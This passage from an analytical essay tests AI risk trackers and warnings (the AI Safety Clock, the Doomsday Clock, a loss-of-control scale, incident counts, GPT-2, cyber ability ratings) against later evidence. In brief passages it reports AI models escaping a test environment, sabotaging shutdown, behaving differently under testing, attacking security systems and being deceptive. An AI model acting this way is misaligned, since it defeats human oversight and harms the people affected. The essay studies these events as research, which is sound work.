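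The verdict for mid-2025 therefore stands, though the explanation has changed. AI crossed the virology threshold more than five years before the median respondent expected, but the score overstated how much AI could help a novice in the laboratory. The reanalysis gives a good reason to expect more uplift from the models of late 2026, but nobody has measured it. The test has also become much less useful as a warning. As the METR post explains, developers could once cite scores below those of experts as evidence that a model was safe. Now that models beat the experts, a high score doesn't show whether a model can help novices do laboratory work or only answer questions about it.

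After learning the 2025 results, the second panel expected little change. Its median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%, a range so narrow that in a group of 77, only five successes would land in it. The panel answered before the reanalysis appeared, and may have relied too heavily on a single small trial.

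A repeat would cost less than many people assume. The original trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another leading set of biology questions. Time is the greater difficulty, because a team of four took more than a year to set up Active Site's trial, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. The METR post proposes two such trials a year, each covering several models, to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. Even at that pace, the latest results would often be for models that developers had already replaced.

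## Warning clocks, composite indices and incident counts

Researchers could test the virology score because experts had linked it to what novices could do in a laboratory. The trackers best known to the public are rarely linked to anything so specific. Their readings are clock times, warning levels, scores built from many questions, or running totals of news stories. Only some of these could be shown wrong.

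### The AI Safety Clock

IMD's clock is about "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that acts without human oversight and could do serious harm. Midnight is the point at which such AI becomes dangerous to humanity. The school's staff assess AI's sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it works without human input) and execution (how far it can act on the physical world, including infrastructure and weapons). They also consider regulation. IMD says it uses a private dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, plus expert opinion and manual research.

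| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | starting point: fast progress in language models, early AI agents, little physical impact |
| December 2024 | 26 | better agents, open-source models, AI companies' ties with the defence sector |
| February 2025 | 24 | cheap, powerful open models such as DeepSeek's, more agents, US deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, company-wide use of agents, AI weapons |
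| March 2026 | 18 | four leading models in 25 days, agents in mainstream products, military AI |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026. All four moves have been towards midnight, including the four-minute jump that IMD (2025) called the largest so far. IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) says that every meaningful safeguard moves the clock away from midnight, and that the European Union's AI Act had helped to push it back. That effect isn't visible in the published settings, each of which reflects an overall judgement that readers can't break down.

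AI models rarely become less capable, so a clock that depends mostly on what AI can do tends to advance whether or not the danger grows. This makes its record hard to test, because almost anything else that increased between 2024 and 2026, from AI incidents to data centres' electricity use, would correlate with it. A useful test would need periods when the clock moved back, to see whether fewer harmful events followed.

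It is also unclear what a minute on the clock measures. When IMD (2024) announced the first move, it mentioned that the clock runs from 11 p.m. to midnight, a scale of 60 minutes. The clock's creator, Michael Wade, wrote in TIME that 29 minutes to midnight meant the world was "about halfway there". By the same arithmetic, 18 minutes to midnight is 70% of the way. That percentage could refer to progress towards a level of technology, a probability or a length of time, and each would need a different test. If the minutes measured time, the clock would reach midnight in the second half of 2028 at the pace of its first 18 months. IMD rejects that reading and compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery.

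Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* objects that the clock is obscure and that a subsidiary of Neom, the desert city Saudi Arabia is building, funded Wade's post. The funding doesn't affect whether 18 is the right number, but the obscurity makes that hard to check. Wade says the clock is based on hard data, and it may be, but IMD's account of its method gives no rule for turning thousands of news feeds into minutes. Other teams therefore can't repeat the calculation, and outsiders can't tell whether a change in the clock reflects new data or a change of opinion.

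IMD came closer to making a testable statement in March 2026, when it listed developments that might move its clock next. These included agents that work continuously across organisations with little oversight, and models that plan over long periods or coordinate with other AI systems. If IMD had assigned a number of minutes to each development, observers could have checked whether it followed its own rule. The OpenAI model's escape from its test environment in July 2026 seems highly relevant to autonomy, but the clock hadn't moved by early September. The next review may not have been due yet, but critics have made the same complaint for decades about the clock that inspired IMD's.

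### The Doomsday Clock and real crises

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a US magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first nuclear weapons, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf chose its first setting, seven minutes to midnight, because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The magazine's editor set the Clock until 1973, and boards of experts have set it since, according to Lifehacker's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018). The editor and boards have changed it 27 times. Eight of those changes were away from midnight, the last in 2010.

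This record is long enough to compare with actual nuclear crises.

| Crisis | Clock at the time | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | 2 minutes | back to 7 in 1960 |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | 7 minutes | back to 12 in 1963 |
| US nuclear alert during the Arab–Israeli war, October 1973 | 12 minutes | forward to 9 in 1974 |
| Able Archer, a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders took for preparations to attack, November 1983 | 4 minutes | forward to 3 in 1984 |
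| Russian forces mistake a Norwegian research rocket for a missile, January 1995 | 17 minutes | forward to 14 later that year |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan, May 2025 | 89 seconds | forward to 85 seconds in January 2026 |

The readings during these six episodes cover almost the Clock's entire range. The rocket scare came when the Clock was further from midnight than it has ever been. Historians disagree about how close some of these episodes came to war. Six cases chosen for being famous prove little, but they show no sign that crises cluster when the Clock is near midnight.

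The Cuban missile crisis is the hardest case for the Clock. At one point President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at "somewhere between one-in-three and even", as the astronomer Martin Rees recalls in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Remembering the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). The Clock stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout the crisis, yet it has stood closer than that for about half of its history. ClearanceJobs, a US recruitment site for people with security clearances, argues that this is where the Clock stops being useful.

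The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists replies that the Clock tracks trends, including leaders' ability to handle a crisis sensibly, while the Cuban missile crisis lasted only weeks. It adds that few people in 1962 knew how serious the situation was. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off* (2020) is hostile to the Clock but accepts this point. During the crisis, a Soviet naval officer, Vasili Arkhipov, argued against starting a war, and the people who set the Clock could not have known this.

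The first defence is reasonable, but it changes what should count as an error. A measure of trends needn't jump during a crisis, though crises should be more frequent or more severe in years when it reads close to midnight. The second defence excuses the people who set the Clock, but anyone relying on it still gets no warning of a danger the setters learn about only decades later. An AI tracker would have the same weakness if its publishers knew only what developers chose to disclose.

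The 1963 move probably reflected a real fall in danger. After the crisis, the two superpowers installed a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so the world had become safer. But the move came after the crisis, so it could not have warned of it.

The Clock's settings are also hard to compare across decades because it no longer measures the same thing. The Bulletin's boards began to consider climate change in 2007. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), which announced the current record of 85 seconds to midnight, also covers biological threats, AI and the rise of autocracy. That setting is closer to midnight than the two minutes set after the first hydrogen bomb tests, but this doesn't mean the Bulletin thinks nuclear war is more likely now than it was then. The Clock also has no separate reading for AI. The statement mentions military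 use of AI, disinformation and AI-designed pathogens, but if nuclear danger fell while AI danger rose by the same amount, the hands wouldn't move.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* fairly describes the Doomsday Clock as a metaphor. No event short of catastrophe could refute a setting of 85 seconds, since decades of safety could mean that the warning worked or that the world was lucky. Asking whether the Clock gets people to act would be more sensible than asking whether its time is correct.

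### Warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology based its scale on a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks, in which analysts list in advance what would signal the threat and then look for documented cases. The institute lists seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal that the designers did not intend) and drift (gradual loss of good behaviour during use).

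| Level | What it requires | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none of the behaviours anywhere | nobody directly, since a lack of reports is not proof |
| 1 | behaviours only in research or controlled tests | readers of published tests |
| 2 | isolated incidents in products, or several research findings of one behaviour | users and researchers |
| 3 | consistent incidents across products, two or more behaviours in one system, or growing frequency or sophistication | anyone with shared incident records |
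| 4 | widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or a system undermining its safeguards | the public for harm, possibly nobody for concealment |
| 5 | failed controls, useless corrections and harm at scale, or a system pursuing its own goals with effects that spread across other systems | everyone, but too late for a warning |

The institute takes no position on the present level, but its evidence rules out Levels 0 and 1, because it reports that all seven behaviours have appeared and that some of the cases involve products in use. Some of that evidence might even support Level 3. The institute cites a study that found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-written files, and classes this as goal misgeneralisation. Such flaws are a consistent pattern across many projects. But few people would regard insecure code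 from a coding assistant as a step towards losing control of AI, and if a scale treats it as one, users will learn to ignore its warnings.

The OpenAI model's escape is even harder to classify. It happened during a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but the model also acted outside its intended limits and got around its safeguards, which fits part of the description of Level 4. Two careful reviewers could place the same event three levels apart. The institute joins many of its criteria with "and/or", so it is unclear how many a case must meet, and it gives no numbers for words such as "multiple" and "widespread". Levels 1 and 2 also overlap. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. If several laboratories found the same thing in other models, the findings would meet both definitions.

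Still, this scale can be checked in a way that the clocks can't, because each level describes events. Two teams could grade the same 50 case files separately, and their rate of agreement would show within weeks whether the definitions are clear enough to apply consistently. The scale's forecasting value is harder to establish. Isolated incidents must come before repeated ones, so Level 2 will nearly always precede Level 3 even if the scale has no forecasting value. It would be more informative to measure the share of Level 2 behaviours that go on to reach Level 3, and how long they take. The institute would also have to count only incidents from a set period, such as the past 12 months, because otherwise the level could never fall.

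Even with better definitions, the count would miss behavior that models conceal. Some models behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, as the institute's own examples show. A model that did this well would leave few documented cases, so the reading would stay low even when the danger was high.

### A health index that met its pandemic

Composite indices are rarely tested by the event they were built for, but the Global Health Security Index was tested by a pandemic within months of its release. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019 with the Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers answered 140 questions about each of 195 countries, covering subjects such as laboratory capacity, emergency plans and the health system, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100. The United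 States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand ranked 35th and Vietnam 50th.

COVID-19 outcomes seemed to reverse the ranking. By the end of 2020 the United States and the United Kingdom had some of the highest reported death rates among rich countries, while New Zealand and Vietnam had hardly any deaths. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had coped. In the title of their paper, Aitken and colleagues (2020) called the index predictive "but in the opposite direction".

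These studies relied on reported cases and deaths, which can make well-prepared countries look worse for two reasons. Such countries tend to be richer and so have older populations, and COVID-19 is far deadlier for older people. They also have better laboratories and registers, so they record more of their deaths. Because detection counts towards a country's index score, better detection could both raise the score and make the outcome look worse.

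An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a pandemic typically kills 1,000 in every 100,000 people over 65 and 50 in every 100,000 younger people. Suppose also that, of two countries, the one with the younger population records only a quarter of its pandemic deaths.

| Per 100,000 people | Older country | Younger country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 4% |
| Deaths expected for that age mix | 240 | 88 |
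| Deaths that occurred | 200 | 132 |
| Deaths recorded | 200 | 33 |
| Deaths that occurred, relative to expected | 0.83 | 1.50 |

The older country did six times worse than the other on recorded deaths, but almost twice as well after adjusting for age and missing records.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made both adjustments with real data. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period, and compared them with the number expected from each country's age structure. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores on the index had lower mortality. The finding needs some caution because several of the researchers had worked on the index. Also, in countries with poor death registers, excess deaths are estimated with statistical models, which may use some of the same facts about health systems as the index.

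Not every adjusted measure favoured the index. After allowing for age and undetected infections, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with low infection rates. Higher index scores therefore went with worse outcomes, better outcomes or neither, depending on which outcome researchers measured. Excess deaths adjusted for age are the best of these measures of harm, and on that basis the early verdict was too harsh. The index still did not indicate that its top-ranked country would do so badly, probably because it scored what a government could do and not whether leaders would do it.

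A similar reversal could easily happen with rankings of AI developers, because a company with good monitoring will discover and disclose more incidents than a careless one. If someone tested the Future of Life Institute's safety grades against the number of incidents each company reported, the companies with the best grades might look the most dangerous.

### What an incident count measures

The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it qualifies and group reports of the same event into one incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to search news articles for events involving AI, sort them and group articles about the same event. It also includes hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm. Because their rules differ,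 the two sources can give very different totals for the same year.

Both begin with the news, so an incident that no journalist hears about will usually be missing. What they record is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose that over some years the use of AI grows fourfold, the risk per use halves, and journalists and editors become three times as likely to record an incident. The count of recorded incidents rises sixfold (4 × 0.5 × 3), but actual harmful incidents only double (4 × 0.5). The count would also rise sixfold if risk per use rose sixfold and nothing else changed, so you can't tell from the count alone which of these happened.

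The share of incidents that gets recorded can change for ordinary reasons. One person has compiled about half of the reports in the AI Incident Database, so a change in that person's interests or free time could change the trend. Journalists also started to write far more about AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so a chatbot's bad advice that would have gone unnoticed in 2019 could make headlines in 2024. The most recent year's count is always too low because editors are still adding incidents.

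A plain count also gives a rude chatbot the same weight as a fatal crash. If a few AI incidents account for most of the risk, as a few nuclear precursors did, the total will mostly follow common, minor incidents and could fall in the year of the worst event so far. Separate counts for each severity level help, although the top level may contain too few incidents to show a trend.

The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024. A statistical model built on it projects that by 2030 the yearly number could be 6 to 11 times higher, with the fastest growth in malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI systems. That would take growth of 43% to 62% a year for five years. In the model, incidents multiply by a constant factor each year, but the factor can change around 2021, when the count began to climb steeply. Recent years get extra weight. Its developers tested it by forecasting 2022 to 2024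 from earlier data. It did much better than a simple average of recent years in 2024, when incidents surged, but did not beat that average every time.

That back-test is weak support for a forecast so far ahead. It covers only three years, and the developers then used its errors to tune the model's range of uncertainty, so the same years can't also confirm that the range is right. The benchmark was also easy to beat on a rising series, because it did not extend the past trend. And a constant growth factor can't last indefinitely, because growth in use will slow once most people and companies have adopted AI.

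The count for 2030 will show whether the forecast was right, whereas neither clock can be checked this way. But the forecast only predicts what the database will contain. If the volunteers quit, it would fail even though the world was no safer. An eightfold rise in the count would fulfil the forecast even if it happened because editors had begun using AI to search the news, and such a rise would not be evidence of danger.

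Comparing two sources can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both miss. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the database listed 200 incidents in a year, the monitor listed 300 and 60 appeared in both, the estimated total would be 200 × 300 / 60 = 1,000, of which 560 were in neither. The method assumes that the two sources find incidents independently. But both depend on the press, so they are likely to include the same widely reported events and miss the same obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate would still be worth repeating each year, because a change in the estimated share of incidents recorded would be a sign that the trend in the raw count was misleading.

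A rising incident count shows that more harmful events have come to public notice, which helps a regulator decide how many investigators to hire. The first confirmed incident of a new kind is also informative, even if records are patchy, because it proves that such incidents can happen. Estimating risk also requires a measure of how much the systems are used. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and some companies publish the distance their driverless cars have driven, so researchers can compare crashes per million miles over time and with human drivers. Few developers of chatbots and AI agents publish an equivalent measure of use.

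## Alarms about particular AI systems that proved too high or too low

Incident counts describe AI as a whole, but developers, governments and experts have also warned about single systems and events. Some of these warnings are old enough to compare with what followed. In each case it matters who gave the warning, who judged it later, and whether people's response to it could explain the outcome.

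### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. The company said it was "not sure" that withholding the full model was right.

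Larger versions followed in May and August. With the August release, OpenAI said that misuse of that version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan to publish the full model. This warning was more testable than most because OpenAI named evidence that would have supported it.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, nine months after the warning, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. In its longer report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company judged the threat from people with little skill to be less immediate than it had thought, and conceded that state-backed groups were hard to observe. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, a US graduate school, showed that misuse was possible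 when they trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

No large campaign built on GPT-2 seems to have come to light, and OpenAI's decision to withhold the model at first can't explain much of this. The delay may have prevented some misuse before November, but other groups had already released larger language models by then, and anyone has been able to download GPT-2 since. If it had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, the harm should have appeared after the release.

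OpenAI both issued the warning and later assessed it, so outside opinion is useful. EFF, a US digital rights group, argued within weeks of the announcement that hinting at dangers without backing them up was itself risky. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

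Jack Clark, who co-wrote the original announcement, revisited it five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) and described its claims about safety and policy as "very confident". In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he concluded that people who forecast AI risks often foresee the right thing but have a poor record on its timing, scale and severity. GPT-2 fits that pattern well. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation now make up most of the malicious incidents in MIT's tracker, much as OpenAI expected. The alarm therefore counts as false for GPT-2 itself but early for language models in general.

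### The 2024 elections

Warnings about AI and elections turned out similarly, but these predictions included a date. In June 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from AI-generated falsehoods. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It drew on a survey of about 1,500 experts and cited elections in which nearly three billion people could vote. That month, thousands of people in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

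Later studies found much less disruption than these warnings suggested. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, published in November 2024, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election, though there was too little data on voters' behaviour to be certain. A month later, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* examined cases compiled by the magazine WIRED. In 39 of them, nobody had intended to deceive. For most of the others, the makers could have produced something similar cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024.

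Preventive measures may explain part of this. US regulators banned AI-generated voices in automated calls soon after the New Hampshire incident, 20 technology companies signed an agreement to fight deceptive AI content, and Meta said its image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of US candidates in the month before election day. But Kapoor and Narayanan's finding about cheap fakes suggests that these measures were not decisive. If a well-made fake could have swung an election, people could still have made one in many ways without AI.

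In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, citing among its reasons the undisclosed use of digital technology and AI in the campaign. The main concern was the coordinated promotion of one candidate on TikTok, not fabricated recordings. The election therefore counts as a correct prediction of AI disruption in 2024 only if a reviewer includes recommendation algorithms and networks of fake accounts, rather than just AI-generated fakes.

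The warnings were too high if read as predictions that AI fakes would decide elections in 2024. But their actual wording was too vague to be proved wrong, because Schmidt didn't say what would count as a mess and the World Economic Forum ranked risks without giving probabilities. The Forum's ranking also covered misinformation of every kind, over a period that ran to early 2026.

### Ratings of cyber ability

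The clearest cases of ratings that proved too low concern how well AI models can attack computer systems. OpenAI rated this ability "low" for its models during 2024, including o1 that December. It moved to "medium" with its deep research tool in February 2025, and in August 2025 it still rated GPT-5 below "high". Google DeepMind warned a little sooner, announcing in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its alert threshold for cyberattacks, though not the critical level.

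The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested cyber ability since 2023, recorded a similar starting point. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of early 2024 could barely complete beginners' tasks, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert-level tasks.

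Such tasks test one skill at a time, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out an attack with many stages. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder. AISI has since built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest so far.

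| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | small and weakly defended | follows many standard security practices |
| Route deliberately left open | yes | no |
| Security staff responding to the attack | none | none |
| Successful runs | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10, GPT-5.5 2 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The difference between the results on the two cyber ranges is too large to be luck. Three successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of about 7% to 65%, while 12 in 12 on a harder network give 74% to 100%. The newer model was also cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range, and its chief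 executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

Several of the conditions made the models' work easier. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, so the results don't describe what a member of the public can do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold. No security staff were on watch, so the test didn't show whether a model could stay hidden or keep its access on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks, which left less to search through but also fewer ways in. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes may be able to do more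 than the range requires.

These results show that AISI's forecasts of AI cyber capability were too low. AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of 2.8 times over a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate for tasks completed with 80% reliability was 4.7 months, which implies growth of almost six times. The next models exceeded both projections.

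Nothing published so far settles whether the ratings of 2024 and 2025 were also too low. OpenAI's "low" rating for o1 applied only to that model, so results from a much stronger model two years later can't show that the rating was wrong. Someone would have to test o1 again with better methods.

A retest may raise the old scores, because AISI finds that models get further when they can generate more text while working, and its earlier tests allowed less. On The Last Ones, it allowed the newest models up to 100 million tokens (the units in which models read and write text), but allowed GPT-4o, a model from 2024, only 10 million. A tenfold increase probably wouldn't have let GPT-4o finish the range, but the token limit could have determined the rating of models that had come close to a threshold.

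### The first "critical" rating

OpenAI's next rating was more successful. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "critical", the top level of its scale for cyber ability. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). One piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on a test of known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only "high".

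The models ranked in the same order in AISI's test three months later. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI knew OpenAI's rating when it ran the test, but checking whether a model has compromised a network leaves less room for bias than asking a panel for its opinion. AISI concluded that its results support the "critical" rating.

The evaluators do not fully agree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of "critical" requires success against hardened targets, so the disagreement may depend on how much protection makes a target "hardened". AISI's result also doesn't quite meet one of OpenAI's criteria, that a model can carry out an attack from end to end, because the model started with unintended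 access. AISI plans to separate the two stages in the next version of its range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, so OpenAI's precautions could not have affected any of these results. But the results don't show whether anyone has been harmed.

### Warnings about attacks

The relevant warning about harm came from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2026 the alliance said AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. Verdicts on that warning have changed quickly.

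The journalist Alexander Martin reported that in late September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still saw no matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws, but its chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

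The later statement may be consistent with the earlier ones, because attackers can use AI in more of their attacks without the total number rising much, and victims' reports take time to arrive. Still, someone scoring the June warning in October would have recorded no sign of the predicted attacks, but in December would have recorded a probable hit with a lead time of about three months.

The rise in attacks is also less clear support for the June warning than it seems. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC believes that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The rise therefore shows that attackers could do more harm with models weaker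 than those rated "critical", but not that the "critical" models are dangerous in practice. The NCSC is also part of GCHQ, one of the agencies behind the June warning, so the same organisation helped to issue the warning and to judge it. A count of insurance claims or of victims' own reports would be a more independent check.

Defenders may have prevented a larger or earlier rise. Software makers fixed flaws at an unusual rate over the summer, partly because they were using AI to find them. This is the problem of prevented harm again. Everyone who uses the same software receives the same fixes, so there is no comparison group of companies that ignored the warning.

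### How developers set capability thresholds

The wording of capability thresholds often leaves room for opposite verdicts, as in the disagreement over what counts as a hardened target. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how developers should set these thresholds, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer first states the largest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then uses a model of how harm could occur to derive a measurable level of AI ability, and pairs that level with a measurable standard for its safeguards. If an AI system reaches the ability level and the safeguards do not meet their standard, the developer stops.

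Suppose a developer will accept a 0.1% chance per year that criminals use its model to do more than $1 billion of damage. It estimates that 20 groups a year will try and that its safeguards will stop 90% of them, which leaves two. Each can then have at most a 0.05% chance of success. The developer would find the test score at which a model gives a criminal group that chance, and set the threshold somewhat lower as a safety margin. If better safeguards stopped 99% of the groups, a 0.5% chance would be acceptable, and the threshold could be higher.

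Few of these figures are known. The hardest to estimate is the link between a test score and an attacker's chance of success, which is the link that the laboratory trial with novices tested for biology and found weaker than experts had assumed. In practice, developers mostly describe an ability in words. These are OpenAI's two criteria for "critical" cyber ability, either of which is enough:

- with no human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them
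- starting from nothing more than a general goal, the model can plan a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from end to end

OpenAI has used nearly the same wording since the first version of its framework in December 2023, so it did not adjust the alarm level to fit Astra's results. This is a strength, but the wording leaves open how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target "hardened", and the verdicts on Astra depended on the meaning of "hardened".

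SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to limits in the science. The grades measure whether a commitment is written down, not whether it is good or whether the developer keeps it. Several developers have revised their frameworks since.

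California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company broke a promise as vague as "consider" a pause. SaferAI also found that several developers measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company accepts the risks of what the others have already released, the alarm level can rise for all of them without any company deciding to raise it.

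Some changes to frameworks have followed experience. When Anthropic published the third version of its policy in February 2026, it said preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high.

After the July 2026 escape, which led to a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI says its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in, but they protected the models it sold and were not in force in that test. It now requires safeguards during development as well as after release. It also wrote a new test based on the incident, which tempts a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked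 those systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

SaferAI found other changes harder to explain. Some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without giving a reason, and without a change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer learned something or lowered its standards. Unexplained revisions affect checks of a threshold against later evidence in the same way that revised data affects a back-test, because the threshold on the website today may not be the one in force when the developer made its decision.

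### Alarms that nobody can score yet

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons, which was the relevant threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed this threshold. OpenAI took the same precaution in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer.

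Eighteen months without a biological attack are almost no evidence on whether these precautions were necessary. A period that long without an attack is only about 1.02 times as likely under the biosecurity survey's lower annual risk (0.3%) as under its higher one (1.5%). The safeguards may also have prevented misuse. The laboratory trial with novices is better evidence, because its participants roughly fitted Anthropic's description. They got no clear benefit from AI, which suggests the threshold was still some way off. But the trial was too small to settle the matter, so "we cannot rule it out" remained true.

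A statement that a developer "cannot rule out" that a system meets a danger threshold describes the evidence, and weak evidence is enough to make it correct. It can be scored only if someone later collects better evidence, as OpenAI did for Astra, when it moved from "cannot rule out" in August to "meets the threshold" in September. OpenAI made both judgements, and one such case doesn't show that precautionary alarms are usually right.

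OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to check. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

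The alarm about GPT-2 can be judged because OpenAI eventually released the model and people could see what happened. If a model is never released, the absence of public incidents doesn't show whether withholding it was justified. Its developer could still let outside researchers run it in a sealed environment and compare it with its successor. If the two behaved alike, that would suggest either that the alarm was too high or that releasing the successor was careless.

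### Why the cases give no error rate

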